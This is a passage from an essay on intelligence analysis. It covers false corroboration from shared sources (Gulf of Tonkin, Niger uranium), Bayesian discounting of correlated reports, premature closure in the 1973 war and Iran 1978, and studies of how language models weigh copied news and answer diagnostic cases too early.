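The intercepted battle report convinced many officials that North Vietnam had attacked on 4 August. Admiral Sharp, the Pacific commander, said that it "pins it down better than anything so far". The message was genuine, but it described the clash of 2 August, when North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked the Maddox in daylight. During that fight, American listening posts had heard a lot of radio traffic between the boats and their headquarters. On 4 August they heard none apart from the battle report. This silence was probably the best independent evidence available, but officials gave it little weight.

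NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the reply that Hanyok was answering, grants that he argued even more convincingly than earlier historians that no attack took place, but disputes his charge that the agency mishandled or skewed the intercepts. The Naval Institute article goes further than Hanyok's reply and accuses Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, of deliberately distorting the evidence. The dispute over motive doesn't change the count of independent sources. The sonar reports came from the ship's own noise, the radar contacts probably from wave tops, the warning from a misread fragment and the battle report from a different day. None was copied from another, so a search for copied text would not have found the problem. They agreed because people interpreted the other reports in light of the warning.

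### Uranium from Niger

Allied intelligence services can create false corroboration by exchanging reports without revealing where they came from. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the CIA's collectors reported on 15 October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq, and sent a second report with "more details" on 5 February 2002. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'* recounts that a week later the Defense Intelligence Agency issued an assessment that Iraq was probably looking for uranium abroad, which Vice President Cheney read the same day. He could have counted three documents from two agencies, but the CIA had received its reports from a foreign service, and the Defense Intelligence Agency was relying on the CIA.

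Copies of documents describing the sale later reached Washington. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, State Department analysts suspected by October 2002 that they were fakes, but the CIA didn't obtain and examine them until well after they became available, and a Senate committee criticized it for the delay. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the documents were forgeries. The CIA eventually concluded that the foreign service's original reports were also based on the forgeries, according to the 2005 commission report that described Curveball.

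The British government said that its evidence was separate from the forgeries, and President Bush had cited the British in his State of the Union address that January. In July 2004 an inquiry under Lord Butler found that Britain had credible intelligence from "several different sources" that Iraqi officials had tried to buy uranium from Niger in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*. *The 'uranium from Africa' claim* (Jones and Smith, 2004) reproduces a submission that two members of Parliament had sent the inquiry a month earlier, setting out "grave doubts" about the claim. Because the British services never published their sources, outsiders can't check whether any of them led back to the forgeries.

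The two governments were also making different claims. An Iraqi approach in 1999 would support the claim that Iraq wanted uranium, but it wouldn't show that Niger had agreed to ship any. So it matters which claim each source supports, as well as how many sources there are.

### What an extra report is worth

Suppose a report is right with probability $r$, whichever way the truth turns out. Its odds of being right are then $r$ to $1-r$. If several reports make the same claim and their errors are independent, each one multiplies the odds of the claim by that ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

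$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} + \sum_i \log\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}$$

$P_0$ is the probability before anyone reads the reports, and $P$ is the probability afterwards. Independence here means that if one report is mistaken, the others are no more likely to be mistaken.

Suppose that a drone strike and an accident seemed equally likely beforehand as causes of the 15:00 depot explosion, and that a report like the resident's is right 65% of the time. One report makes the odds of a drone strike 65 to 35, or 1.857 to 1. If the analyst counts the resident, the news site and the agency separately, the odds become 1.857³, or 6.4 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. But the news site and the agency only repeat the resident, so the correct probability is 65%.

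Partial dependence is harder. Imagine $k$ officials who each estimate the number of dead, where every estimate has the same error variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of their estimates has variance $v[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$. Independent estimates would give $v/k$, so the $k$ officials are worth only

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives this formula for estimates with normally distributed errors that share one source. As $k$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand officials are worth about 3.3.

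The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no questions, which most crisis questions are. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out exact weights for a case with two sources and three reports from each. Each source has an opinion that may be wrong, and each report may garble that opinion. They held the reliability of a single report at 0.65 and varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. If all six reports agree and the starting odds are even, the results are as follows.

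| Error correlation within a source | Three agreeing reports are worth | Probability with all six reports | Probability using the effective-number formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.892 | 0.911 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.829 | 0.844 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

In the row for 0.3, a source is right about 75% of the time and each report garbles it about 20% of the time (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65). With three matching reports, we can be nearly certain what the source thinks, but the source is still wrong one time in four. An unlimited number of matching reports would therefore be worth only about 1.77 independent ones, compared with 3.3 under the formula. So the formula overstates the value of repetition for yes-or-no claims, slightly with three reports but badly with fifty.

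The 0.65 is invented, and nobody knows the real correlation between a ministry and a news agency. The range is still useful because it shows that the same six reports can justify anything from 78% to 98%, depending on facts that don't appear in their text.

### Why the text of the reports can't settle it

At 15:20 the defence ministry says that it is treating the explosion as an attack but gives no grounds. It may have radar data, or an official may have read the resident's post. Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports can handle both possibilities correctly. The proof below uses the same numbers.

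1. An attack and an accident start out equally likely. The resident and the ministry are each right 65% of the time, and both point to an attack.
2. If the ministry copied the resident, its statement adds nothing. The probability of an attack is 0.65.
3. If the ministry has its own evidence, both are right with probability 0.65² = 0.4225 and both are wrong with probability 0.35² = 0.1225. Since they agree, one of these must be the case, and the probability of an attack is 0.4225 / (0.4225 + 0.1225) = 0.775.
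4. The statements read the same either way, so a rule that sees only the statements must give the same answer either way. No single number equals both 0.65 and 0.775. The best compromise, 0.713, is off by 0.063 in each case, and any other number is off by more in one of them.

This holds even though the rule is given the exact reliability of each source. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help either, because the same bound then applies to the average error.

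If an analyst knows that ministries copy social media half the time, the right estimate is 0.694. This is closer to the estimate for a copied report because copied reports always agree, while independent reports this unreliable agree only 54.5% of the time. It is the best estimate on average, but it is too high whenever the ministry copied and too low whenever it didn't. To do better, the analyst has to learn something about the ministry's evidence, for example by asking whether it has a radar track.

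Similar wording is an unreliable clue to copying. In one of Bara's experiments, a small language model read invented memos about a company's revenue and wrote a report on each. A standard method then grouped the reports by how similar their explanations sounded. Rewriting the explanations in a different style changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of separate memos behind the reports changed it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Bara designed this as an artificial stress test, so it doesn't measure how often such methods fail on real news.

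Another experiment applies to anyone who runs one model many times and pools the answers. With a single reading of a memo, a 95% interval contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo, pooled as if they were independent, it did so 26% of the time. The model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time (its errors had a correlation of about 0.72), so the extra readings made the interval much narrower without making the estimate much more accurate. When 16 readings came from 16 separate memos, treating them as independent worked as well as tracking their origins.

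Bara notes that two reports with separate origins may still share a cause that nobody recorded, so even complete records of where each report came from can't establish that the reports are independent. The destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin had separate equipment and crews, but they were in the same storm and had received the same warning.

### How models treat copied news

Copying is normal in journalism. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017–2019 for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. This is a lower bound, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many articles' partners. They classified 150 of the linked pairs, and the most common reasons for the copying were news agency stories (52 pairs), sharing between papers with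 the same owner (40) and other syndication (22). Another 27 pairs were false matches caused by standard text such as login notices. Removing that text before matching fixed most of these errors and left the share at 18.9%.

They then tested whether four language models treat copies as confirmation. They invented people and outlets so that the reports would be a model's only information about a claim, and asked each model whether each of 80 false claims was true. The table gives the share each model accepted.

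| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, which is reasonable because they had no other way to tell true claims from false ones. The mistake is that two small models changed their answers after seeing the same text twice more. The smaller increases for the two Gemini models could be chance. All four models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

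The note about a single source had little effect on the two small models. It should have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate to about 64%, the rate for a single report, but that model rejected every claim, including the true ones. A plain table that gave the same original source for every report had almost the same effect on Gemini. When the researchers falsely labelled the copies as independent, acceptance didn't rise significantly for any model. False provenance labels are therefore fairly unlikely to make a model accept a hoax, but wrongly attributing reports to a single source can make it reject real news.

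Another option is to remove the copies from the model's input, but they have to be found first. Text matching caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had trimmed the way client newspapers trim news agency stories, but none of the 600 articles that phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had paraphrased.

A second test, which compares names, numbers and quotations, did better. It treats the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are new. It caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of journalists' articles that shared a source with another article, because journalists usually add a few names and figures when they rewrite a press release.

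The researchers ran both tests on real articles that carried invented claims, then showed the model only one report from each group of copies. Phi4's acceptance of lies spread through AI rewrites fell from 67% to 14%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had been making it more likely to accept those too. When two outlets colluded on a lie without copying each other, removing copies made almost no difference.

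### When counting each source once backfires

The obvious fix is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 invented cases with two sources and three reports each, telling models to use each source's earliest report and ignore the others. The prompt gave every number needed to calculate the exact answer, so they could measure how far each model's probability was from it.

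Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without any instruction. When given the instruction, they followed the rule every time, and their answers got worse wherever the extra reports carried information. When all six reports were independent, their mean squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, a typical error of about 21 percentage points. When each source's three reports always agreed with one another, the instruction did not reduce their accuracy.

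GPT-6 Luna, which ran with no reasoning, tended to stay near the starting probability whatever the reports said. The instruction cut its squared error on the independent reports from 0.079 to 0.065. The model hardly ever calculated the rule's answer, and almost all of its matches came when that answer equalled the starting probability. But the instruction moved its answers in the right direction on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave repeated reports too much weight. The instruction made its answers worse when the correlation within a source was 0 or 0.3 and better when it was 0.6 or 1.

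The news-copy experiment and this one are compatible because they test different kinds of repetition. A reprint of an agency story adds nothing, so it's right to count the story only once. But three reporters who each interviewed the fire chief together give a better idea of what he said than one of them does. The models also made different errors. Llama 3.2 and phi4 counted copies as new evidence, and removing the copies corrected that error. Opus and Sol didn't make that error, so the instruction could only make them discard information. This illustrates Betts's point that a remedy can introduce errors of its own.

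The best models may still need help with this, because Shao and colleagues gave them the reliability and correlation figures, which no news article does. In a follow-up that described the degree of dependence only in words, Opus came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, although both had done so in all 998 when they had the numbers. The comparison is partly unfair to the models, because the exact answer used figures they hadn't seen, but the follow-up is closer to real work than the original test.

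The choice of rule also matters. Taking each source's earliest report works poorly when its reports disagree, because the earliest may differ from the rest. Following the majority of a source's reports gives less than half the error of taking the earliest when the reports are independent, and the two rules do equally well when the reports are copies. Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which told the models that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both over- and under-counting. It never noticeably harmed any of the four main models, but it helped less than the strict rule where the strict rule helped.

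### Recognizing a shared source without using it

A model may correctly identify that two reports share a source and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers, where one clinical trial often produces several publications. In one case, the starting evidence was the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. When asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 answered correctly all ten times. In separate conversations, it was given the later paper from the original trial and asked to judge the combined evidence. It marked that paper as independent confirmation all five times.

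The same happened with two other drug claims. Telling the model to group papers by trial reduced the error from four in five to none in two later cases, and the model still gave credit to the independent trial. These results cover only a handful of medical claims, and repeated runs of the same prompt aren't separate evidence. But asking a model whether two reports share a source evidently isn't enough to check how it will use them.

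Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, compared 13 models on invented disputes where sources disagreed. Changing whether the reports on one side were independent moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55. It moved GPT-6 Sol's by less than one point, because that model always followed the source with the better track record. These disputes had no correct answer, so the figures measure what influenced each model, not its accuracy. GPT-6 Sol's behavior could be a serious weakness in a crisis, when a normally reliable outlet repeats a rumour. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed a different test, in which Shao and colleagues supplied the numbers. The way a prompt presents dependence may matter as much as the choice of model.

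### When models read what models wrote

AI-written pages add a kind of copying that is hard to trace. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's chatbot Grok, nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. A Grokipedia article may look like an independent source even if it only condenses pages that GPT-5.2 could have retrieved itself. This one test shows that a chatbot can cite another chatbot's writing, but not how often this happens or whether it happens with breaking news.

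There are three reasons to expect the loop to cause trouble. Metales and colleagues' results mean that an AI rewrite will get past a filter that looks for copied text, and that its different wording can make it more persuasive than a reprint. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim that appeared in three different wordings, but only 76% of those that appeared in three identical copies. Bara's readings suggest that articles written by the same model will share mistakes, even when the model rereads the original document for each one.

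Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, provide the third reason. In more than ten million trials on arithmetic, science and other problems, they showed models an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator, and measured how often the models adopted it. Models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer if they already leaned toward it. If this carries over to news, a model will be especially likely to believe a page that contains the kind of mistake it would have made itself, and pages written by similar models will tend to contain such mistakes. This is a guess, because Kawada and Kellis didn't test news or AI-written pages. They also found that the same outside evidence could improve a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong model had more correct answers that the evidence could overturn.

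In the depot example, suppose an automated site rewrites report 2 at 14:40 under the headline "Officials probe drone strike on port fuel depot", with a new web address and no link to the resident. A system that retrieves this version at 15:00 has four reports of a drone but still only one witness.

### Trace, group, discount, disclose

Tracing a report means working back to whoever first observed what it describes. Useful clues include agency credits, links, publication times, shared owners, and quotations or errors that two articles have in common. The system should trace each claim rather than each article. Report 3 repeats the resident's claim about a drone, but its toll of twelve comes from a hospital worker, who is a new source. Tracing takes extra searches, which delay the summary when the reader is in a hurry, and it often ends at an anonymous official. The system should then label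 the source "unknown", not "independent".

Grouping gives the model one entry for each set of reports that share an origin. The entry should keep any detail that appears in only one report, as well as any corrections, because an article that revises the death toll from twelve to four is not a copy of the article it corrects. The main drawback is that evidence is lost when the system merges reports that were really separate. In Metales and colleagues' test on real articles, the name-and-number check wrongly merged 1.2% of independent groups. Missed copies are the more serious problem when a story has been copied many times. If a filter has a 92% chance of catching each copy, independently of the others, there is a 57% chance that it misses at least one of ten, and a single source then appears to the model as two or more.

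Discounting means giving each group less weight than its reports would have if they were independent. Since nobody knows how correlated the reports in a group are, it makes sense to calculate the support for a claim at both extremes. If the claim looks well supported even when each group counts once, the uncertainty about sources doesn't matter much. If it looks well supported only when every report counts separately, the account shouldn't state it as fact.

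A builder adding a counting rule to a prompt should first test the prompt with and without it on the model they plan to use, since the same rule helped Luna and hurt Opus. Such tests are cheap. Shao and colleagues paid between 43 cents and $80 per model for 14,400 answers. The builder can also give a system extra copies of a report it already has and check whether its account becomes more certain.

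Disclosure means telling the reader how many origins a claim has. At 17:00 the account of the depot could say, "The reports of a drone trace back to one resident, who says she heard it. The defence ministry is treating the explosion as an attack but has given no grounds." This is longer than "multiple sources report a drone strike", and some readers will skip the extra words. Sometimes the source can't be named, because a journalist may have promised anonymity or an allied service may refuse to say whether its evidence is its own, as the British did over Niger. Bara suggests that cryptography might one day let two parties prove their sources differ without revealing them, but leaves this as an open problem. Even then, the account can say that the ministry has given no grounds, so readers know its statement may be another copy of the resident's post.

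## Keeping rival explanations open

Several independent reports can all be accurate and still leave open what is happening. In September and early October 1973, American and Israeli analysts had plenty of sound reports that Egyptian and Syrian troops were massing opposite Israeli forces. They mostly believed the reports but decided that the Egyptians were holding an exercise and that the Syrians were worried about an Israeli attack. On 6 October, about 100,000 Egyptian soldiers with 1,000 tanks attacked the Israelis along the Suez Canal (Burr, 2003, *The October War and U.S. Policy*). At the same time, 35,000 Syrians with 800 tanks broke through on the Golan Heights.

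### The October 1973 war

Israel appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of its Supreme Court. In its partial report, published in English as *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974), the commission blamed an "obdurate adherence" to what Israelis called "the conception". This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack alone. Burr notes that Israeli intelligence didn't expect the two countries to have the air power they needed before 1975.

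So whenever a new sign of war appeared, analysts looked for a peaceful explanation.

| Sign | How analysts explained it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Syria massed forces of unprecedented size opposite the Golan Heights | A defensive deployment | Preparation for the assault |
| Egypt held large manoeuvres near the canal | An exercise like those of earlier years | Cover for the assault |
| Soviet families began leaving both countries by 4 October | A quarrel between Moscow and the Arabs, or Soviet alarm at the rising tension | Moscow had learned of the decision to go to war |

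These explanations were plausible. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had repeatedly threatened war for two years without starting one. He had also expelled thousands of Soviet advisers in 1972, so another quarrel with Moscow was believable. Matthew Penney, a CIA historian, calls the peaceful reading "a reasonable interpretation of the same facts" in the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013). But the peaceful reading needed a separate explanation for each sign, all of which had to be true at once, while a planned joint attack alone explained every sign. That difference is easy to miss when the signs arrive one at a time.

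Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst gave an attack a 5% chance on 3 October. If Soviet families would leave 60% of the time before an attack and 5% of the time otherwise, their departure raises the chance to 39%. If quarrels with Moscow were common enough that the families would leave 20% of the time with no attack coming, the chance rises only to 14%. Explaining a sign away can therefore be legitimate, but the analyst has to estimate how often the innocent explanation occurs, and then start from 14% instead of 5% when the next sign arrives.

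Some Americans did expect a war. At the end of May, an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau gave better than even odds of major fighting between Egypt and Israel within six months. By autumn the other analysts had forgotten his forecast. Shryock (1977), in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, calls this "the biggest mystery". He had headed the staff that wrote the official American post-mortem in December 1973, but he wrote his 1977 account partly from memory.

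The NSA, whose intercepts had misled Washington over the Gulf of Tonkin, seems to have been right this time. *NSA Was Right* (Keeley, 2023) uses the agency's declassified histories to argue that by September the NSA expected Egypt to attack in early October. CIA analysts took its reports as further evidence of an exercise. Two days before the war, the NSA sent an officer to change their minds, an unusual step then, but she failed. Almost all the original reports are still secret, so this account depends heavily on what the NSA later wrote about itself. The agency had also been sending about 200 reports a week on the preparations, far more than most analysts had time to read.

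In Israel, ministers and commanders met on 3 October and heard an intelligence officer say that war seemed unlikely, and nobody disagreed. The prime minister, Golda Meir, scheduled a discussion of the situation on the borders for the next regular cabinet meeting, on Sunday 7 October. At about 04:30 on 6 October, new intelligence convinced the head of military intelligence that war would begin at 18:00 that day, but it began at about 14:00.

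Washington was slower. In a publication dated 6 October, the CIA wrote that "neither side appears to be bent on initiating hostilities" and that a military adventure would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. The Watch Committee (1973), the interagency group responsible for warning of war, met at 9 a.m. to discuss the fighting, which had begun about an hour earlier. It found "no hard evidence" of a major coordinated offensive. It thought each side had reacted to the other's moves, and that the Egyptians or Syrians might at most have been planning a raid.

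The post-mortem called the intelligence before the war "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", though not conclusive, and the analysts' conclusions "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong. It may overstate how clear the warnings were, since the reviewers knew which reports to look for. Shryock's explanation is that analysts were sure the Arabs would lose and that rational leaders would therefore not attack. The Israelis' calm also reassured the Americans. Ray Cline, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, said afterwards that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves." This reassurance was partly a case of source circularity, because both services were relying on the same Israeli judgment.

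### Iran in 1978

Five years later, American analysts' main belief about Iran was even harder to disprove. They assumed that the Shah would crush the protests against him if they ever became really dangerous, so when he didn't, they concluded that the protests weren't really dangerous. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary "or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". The political scientist Robert Jervis, who reviewed the agency's work on the protests at its request and later published the review in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), traced much of the error to this assumption.

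The assumption was plausible for a ruler with a large army and a feared secret police, but almost no report could count against it. If the protests were small, the Shah had no need to use force. If they grew and he still held back, analysts could conclude that he did not feel threatened. A crackdown would have confirmed that he was as strong as they thought. Only the collapse of his government could clearly refute the assumption, and by the time he left Iran in January 1979, a warning would have been useless.

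A ruler who felt secure was about as likely to show restraint as one who was losing his nerve, so analysts could infer almost nothing from restraint about which kind of ruler they were watching. They needed evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as how he answered ambassadors who asked him in private whether he would order troops to fire.

Although the Israeli conception looks more testable because it named a condition, the aircraft, no troop movement could count against it until the aircraft arrived. Sadat wanted a limited war that would force the United States to intervene diplomatically, and he didn't need to bomb Israeli airfields for that. The condition was a good test of whether Egypt could win an all-out war, but not of whether it would start a war.

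### What counts as premature closure

To test for premature closure (settling on one account, and ceasing to look for others, before the evidence can separate them), somebody has to decide when the evidence *can* separate them. Call the explanation that an account adopts $h$, call any rival that informed people still take seriously $h'$, and call the reports available at time $t$ $E_t$. The evidence separates $h$ from its rivals when, for every $h'$,

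$$\frac{P(h \mid E_t)}{P(h' \mid E_t)} \ge k$$

The choice of threshold $k$ should depend on how serious a mistake would be. If $k$ is 20 and there is only one rival, the favoured explanation needs a probability of about 95%. An account is premature if the writer settles on $h$ and stops looking while $h$ is still less than $k$ times as probable as some rival.

Under this definition, whether an account closed prematurely doesn't depend on whether it turns out to be right. The 14:25 headline about a drone strike was premature even if a drone did hit the depot. An account that kept every serious explanation open until one led by 20 to 1 would not have closed prematurely, even if it proved wrong.

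An early judgment can be justified by background knowledge, because the probabilities in the formula include what people knew before the first report. In a peaceful country where pipelines catch fire every month and nobody has attacked one for decades, an analyst can reasonably call the next fire an accident within minutes. A justified early judgment can also favour one explanation while leaving others open, as in "an accident looks somewhat more likely than an attack, and investigators have not reached the centre of the site".

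People can also act before deciding which explanation is true. On 5 October 1973 Meir asked Washington to pass on a message that covered both explanations of the troop movements: Israel did not intend to attack, if that was what Egypt and Syria feared, but it would respond "with firmness and great strength" if they were planning an attack of their own. Kissinger, the secretary of state, apparently didn't see the message until the next morning.

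Failing to revise is a separate error, in which the evidence already favours a different explanation but the account hasn't changed. The two errors can be hard to tell apart from outside. At 9 a.m. on 6 October the Watch Committee had already dropped the previous day's forecast that there would be no fighting, though it might look as if it was still holding to it. It had replaced the forecast with a theory of mutual escalation, while admitting that it couldn't "clarify the sequence of events". Mutual escalation is a claim about that sequence, so the committee had settled on a new account within about an hour.

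The "ceasing to look" part of the definition matters even when the judgment is correct. Shryock describes an American estimate that India could explode a nuclear device at almost any time. After the agencies published it, reports on the Indian programme almost stopped, and intelligence publications ignored the possibility in the months before India's test in May 1974. The post-mortem asked whether the agencies had felt they could "sit back and relax". By Shryock's account, the answer was a frustrating "perhaps".

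In the depot example, a summary can say at 15:00 that "the cause is unknown; one resident says she heard a drone" without being premature. "Welding accident kills four" is still premature at 17:00, even though it is the more sceptical story and may well be true. A writer who has just dismissed the drone rumour is probably most at risk of this mistake, because the fire chief's statement seems to settle the cause.

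### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, whose articles on human judgment taught CIA analysts about these errors, also designed a procedure against them, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). He set it out in eight steps, which come down to this:

1. List every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues who disagree, before deciding which is likely.
2. List the evidence, including anything that ought to have turned up and hasn't.
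3. Take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally is worthless for choosing between them, however reliable it is.
4. Try to reject explanations, starting with the one that has the most evidence against it. The survivor is the one with the least against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour.
5. Check which few items the conclusion depends on, and what would follow if they were wrong.
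6. Report how likely all the explanations are, and name the future observations that would change the ranking.

The table for the depot, filled in at 17:00, might look like this. The news site and the agency have no separate rows for the drone because they repeat what the resident said.

| Evidence | Drone strike | Welding accident | Sabotage on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident heard a drone just before the blast | Fits | Counts against | Counts against |
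| The ministry is treating it as an attack but gives no grounds | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The neighbour denies involvement and closes its airspace | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Welders were beside the tank that burned first | Counts against | Fits | Counts against |
| Crews have found no drone parts so far | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
| Items against | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The ministry's suspicion and the neighbour's airspace closure would dominate most news articles, but those rows of the table don't help choose between the explanations. A ministry might well suspect an attack near a disputed border whatever the cause, and a neighbouring government that feared retaliation might close its airspace whether or not it was guilty. The evidence in the table slightly favours an accident, but none of it is strong enough to reject either of the other explanations.

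The table also doesn't show how strong each piece of evidence is. A drone can hit a tank that has welders beside it, so a strict scorer would write "fits" across that whole row and lose the best evidence available. The strength of that evidence depends on how unlikely the coincidence would be. Suppose the drone and the accident are the only explanations and start out equally likely. If one tank in twenty has welders beside it at any moment, the fire chief's statement favours the accident by 20 to 1. After weighing that against the resident's report, which is right 65% of the time, the accident is about 91% likely. If welders are beside one tank in three, the accident is only 62% likely. Neither figure reaches the 20 to 1 threshold. Calling to ask how often welders work there would help more than reading ten more articles about drones.

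### Does the procedure help analysts?

Intelligence services have taught analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for decades, but researchers began running controlled trials of it with working analysts only fairly recently. The results have been disappointing. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned ACH and used it with others from the same cohort who used no particular method, on a task whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's final probabilities were slightly more accurate.

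In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use ACH or not, and studied their written working. The analysts trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the researchers saw signs that it might make judgments less consistent and less accurate. This study shares two authors and a similar task with the 2018 one, so together they are probably weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

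Whitesmith (2019) separately tested the version of ACH that the British intelligence community teaches. She found no statistically significant reduction in confirmation bias, or in the tendency to give evidence more weight because of its place in the sequence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people six cases with two possible explanations each, and varied the reliability of the sources and the credibility of the information. The ACH group did no better than the group with no technique, and it also gave weight to evidence that didn't distinguish the explanations, which ACH is meant to prevent.

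These trials gave people a problem with the explanations already listed, so they provide little evidence on whether ACH helps an analyst think of an explanation she would have missed, or whether the finished table helps her colleagues find the weak point in her argument. ACH may have those benefits, but the analysts of 1973 didn't need help thinking of war, which they had been writing about since at least May. With an ACH table, they could have scored the manoeuvres as fitting an exercise and the evacuation as fitting a quarrel with Moscow, and reached the same conclusion. Analysts of Iran could have correctly marked every week without a crackdown as fitting a secure Shah, without asking whether it fitted an insecure one equally well.

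The 2018 study did find that two arithmetic steps made analysts' estimates more accurate. People often give probabilities for rival explanations that don't add up to 100%. An analyst might put the drone at 60%, the accident at 50% and sabotage at 20%, a total of 130%. The researchers moved each analyst's figures to the nearest set that added up to 100% (here 50%, 40% and 10%) and then averaged across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61%. Anyone can apply them without training the analysts, although averaging needs several analysts whose errors differ. Averaging many runs of one language model would probably help much less, since Bara's experiment with company memos showed that a model tends to repeat its own misreadings.

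### Models that answer too early

The most direct measurement of premature closure in language models comes from medicine. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 observations each. A model received ten possible diagnoses and one observation at a time, and after each observation it had to either wait or give a final answer. The researchers marked the point in each case at which the evidence first ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses. They counted any answer before that point as premature, even a correct one, as in the definition above.

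The smallest of the nine models, Qwen3-8B, answered too early in 99.1% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less often, but they frequently kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient, or never answered. Turning on "thinking", the mode in which a model writes out its reasoning before it responds, made the results much worse. The seven models tested this way answered too early in 94–99.7% of cases, and six of them became less accurate. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 72.9% correct to 36.8%. One possible reason is that developers train this mode largely on problems that are complete from the start, so waiting rarely helps, but the researchers didn't test that.

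The models had enough medical knowledge. Those that were still waiting when the evidence became sufficient gave the right diagnosis an average probability of between 0.70 and 0.86. So the researchers took the cases in which a model had answered early and forced it to wait until that point. Depending on the model, between 32.9% and 50.5% of those cases went from failure to success. Some went from success to failure, so the net gains were 30 to 48 percentage points. No real system could use this remedy as it stands, because it depends on knowing in advance when the evidence will be sufficient.

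The order of the evidence also mattered. Shuffling the observations before the marked point changed between 29% and 53% of final outcomes, although the model had received the same facts by then. In a breaking story, the order in which reports arrive is largely accidental. If the fire chief had spoken at 14:10 and the resident had posted at 16:50, the facts at 17:00 would have been the same, but a system that settled on an explanation early might have given the opposite account.

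Feng and colleagues then built a procedure that resembles ACH more than anything else tried with models here. Its library, compiled from other case reports, lists findings that distinguish diseases doctors confuse. At each turn the model has to explain which diagnoses the evidence separates and which are still open. When it proposes an answer, a second copy of the model checks whether the evidence supports that diagnosis over its rivals, and a program checks that every quotation appears in the patient's record. If the answer fails, the model has to wait.

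| Model | Correct, before and after | Answered too early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

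Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem to Qwen3-8B. It rarely answered early, but in three out of five cases it never answered. Telling it to be more careful would probably have worsened its score.

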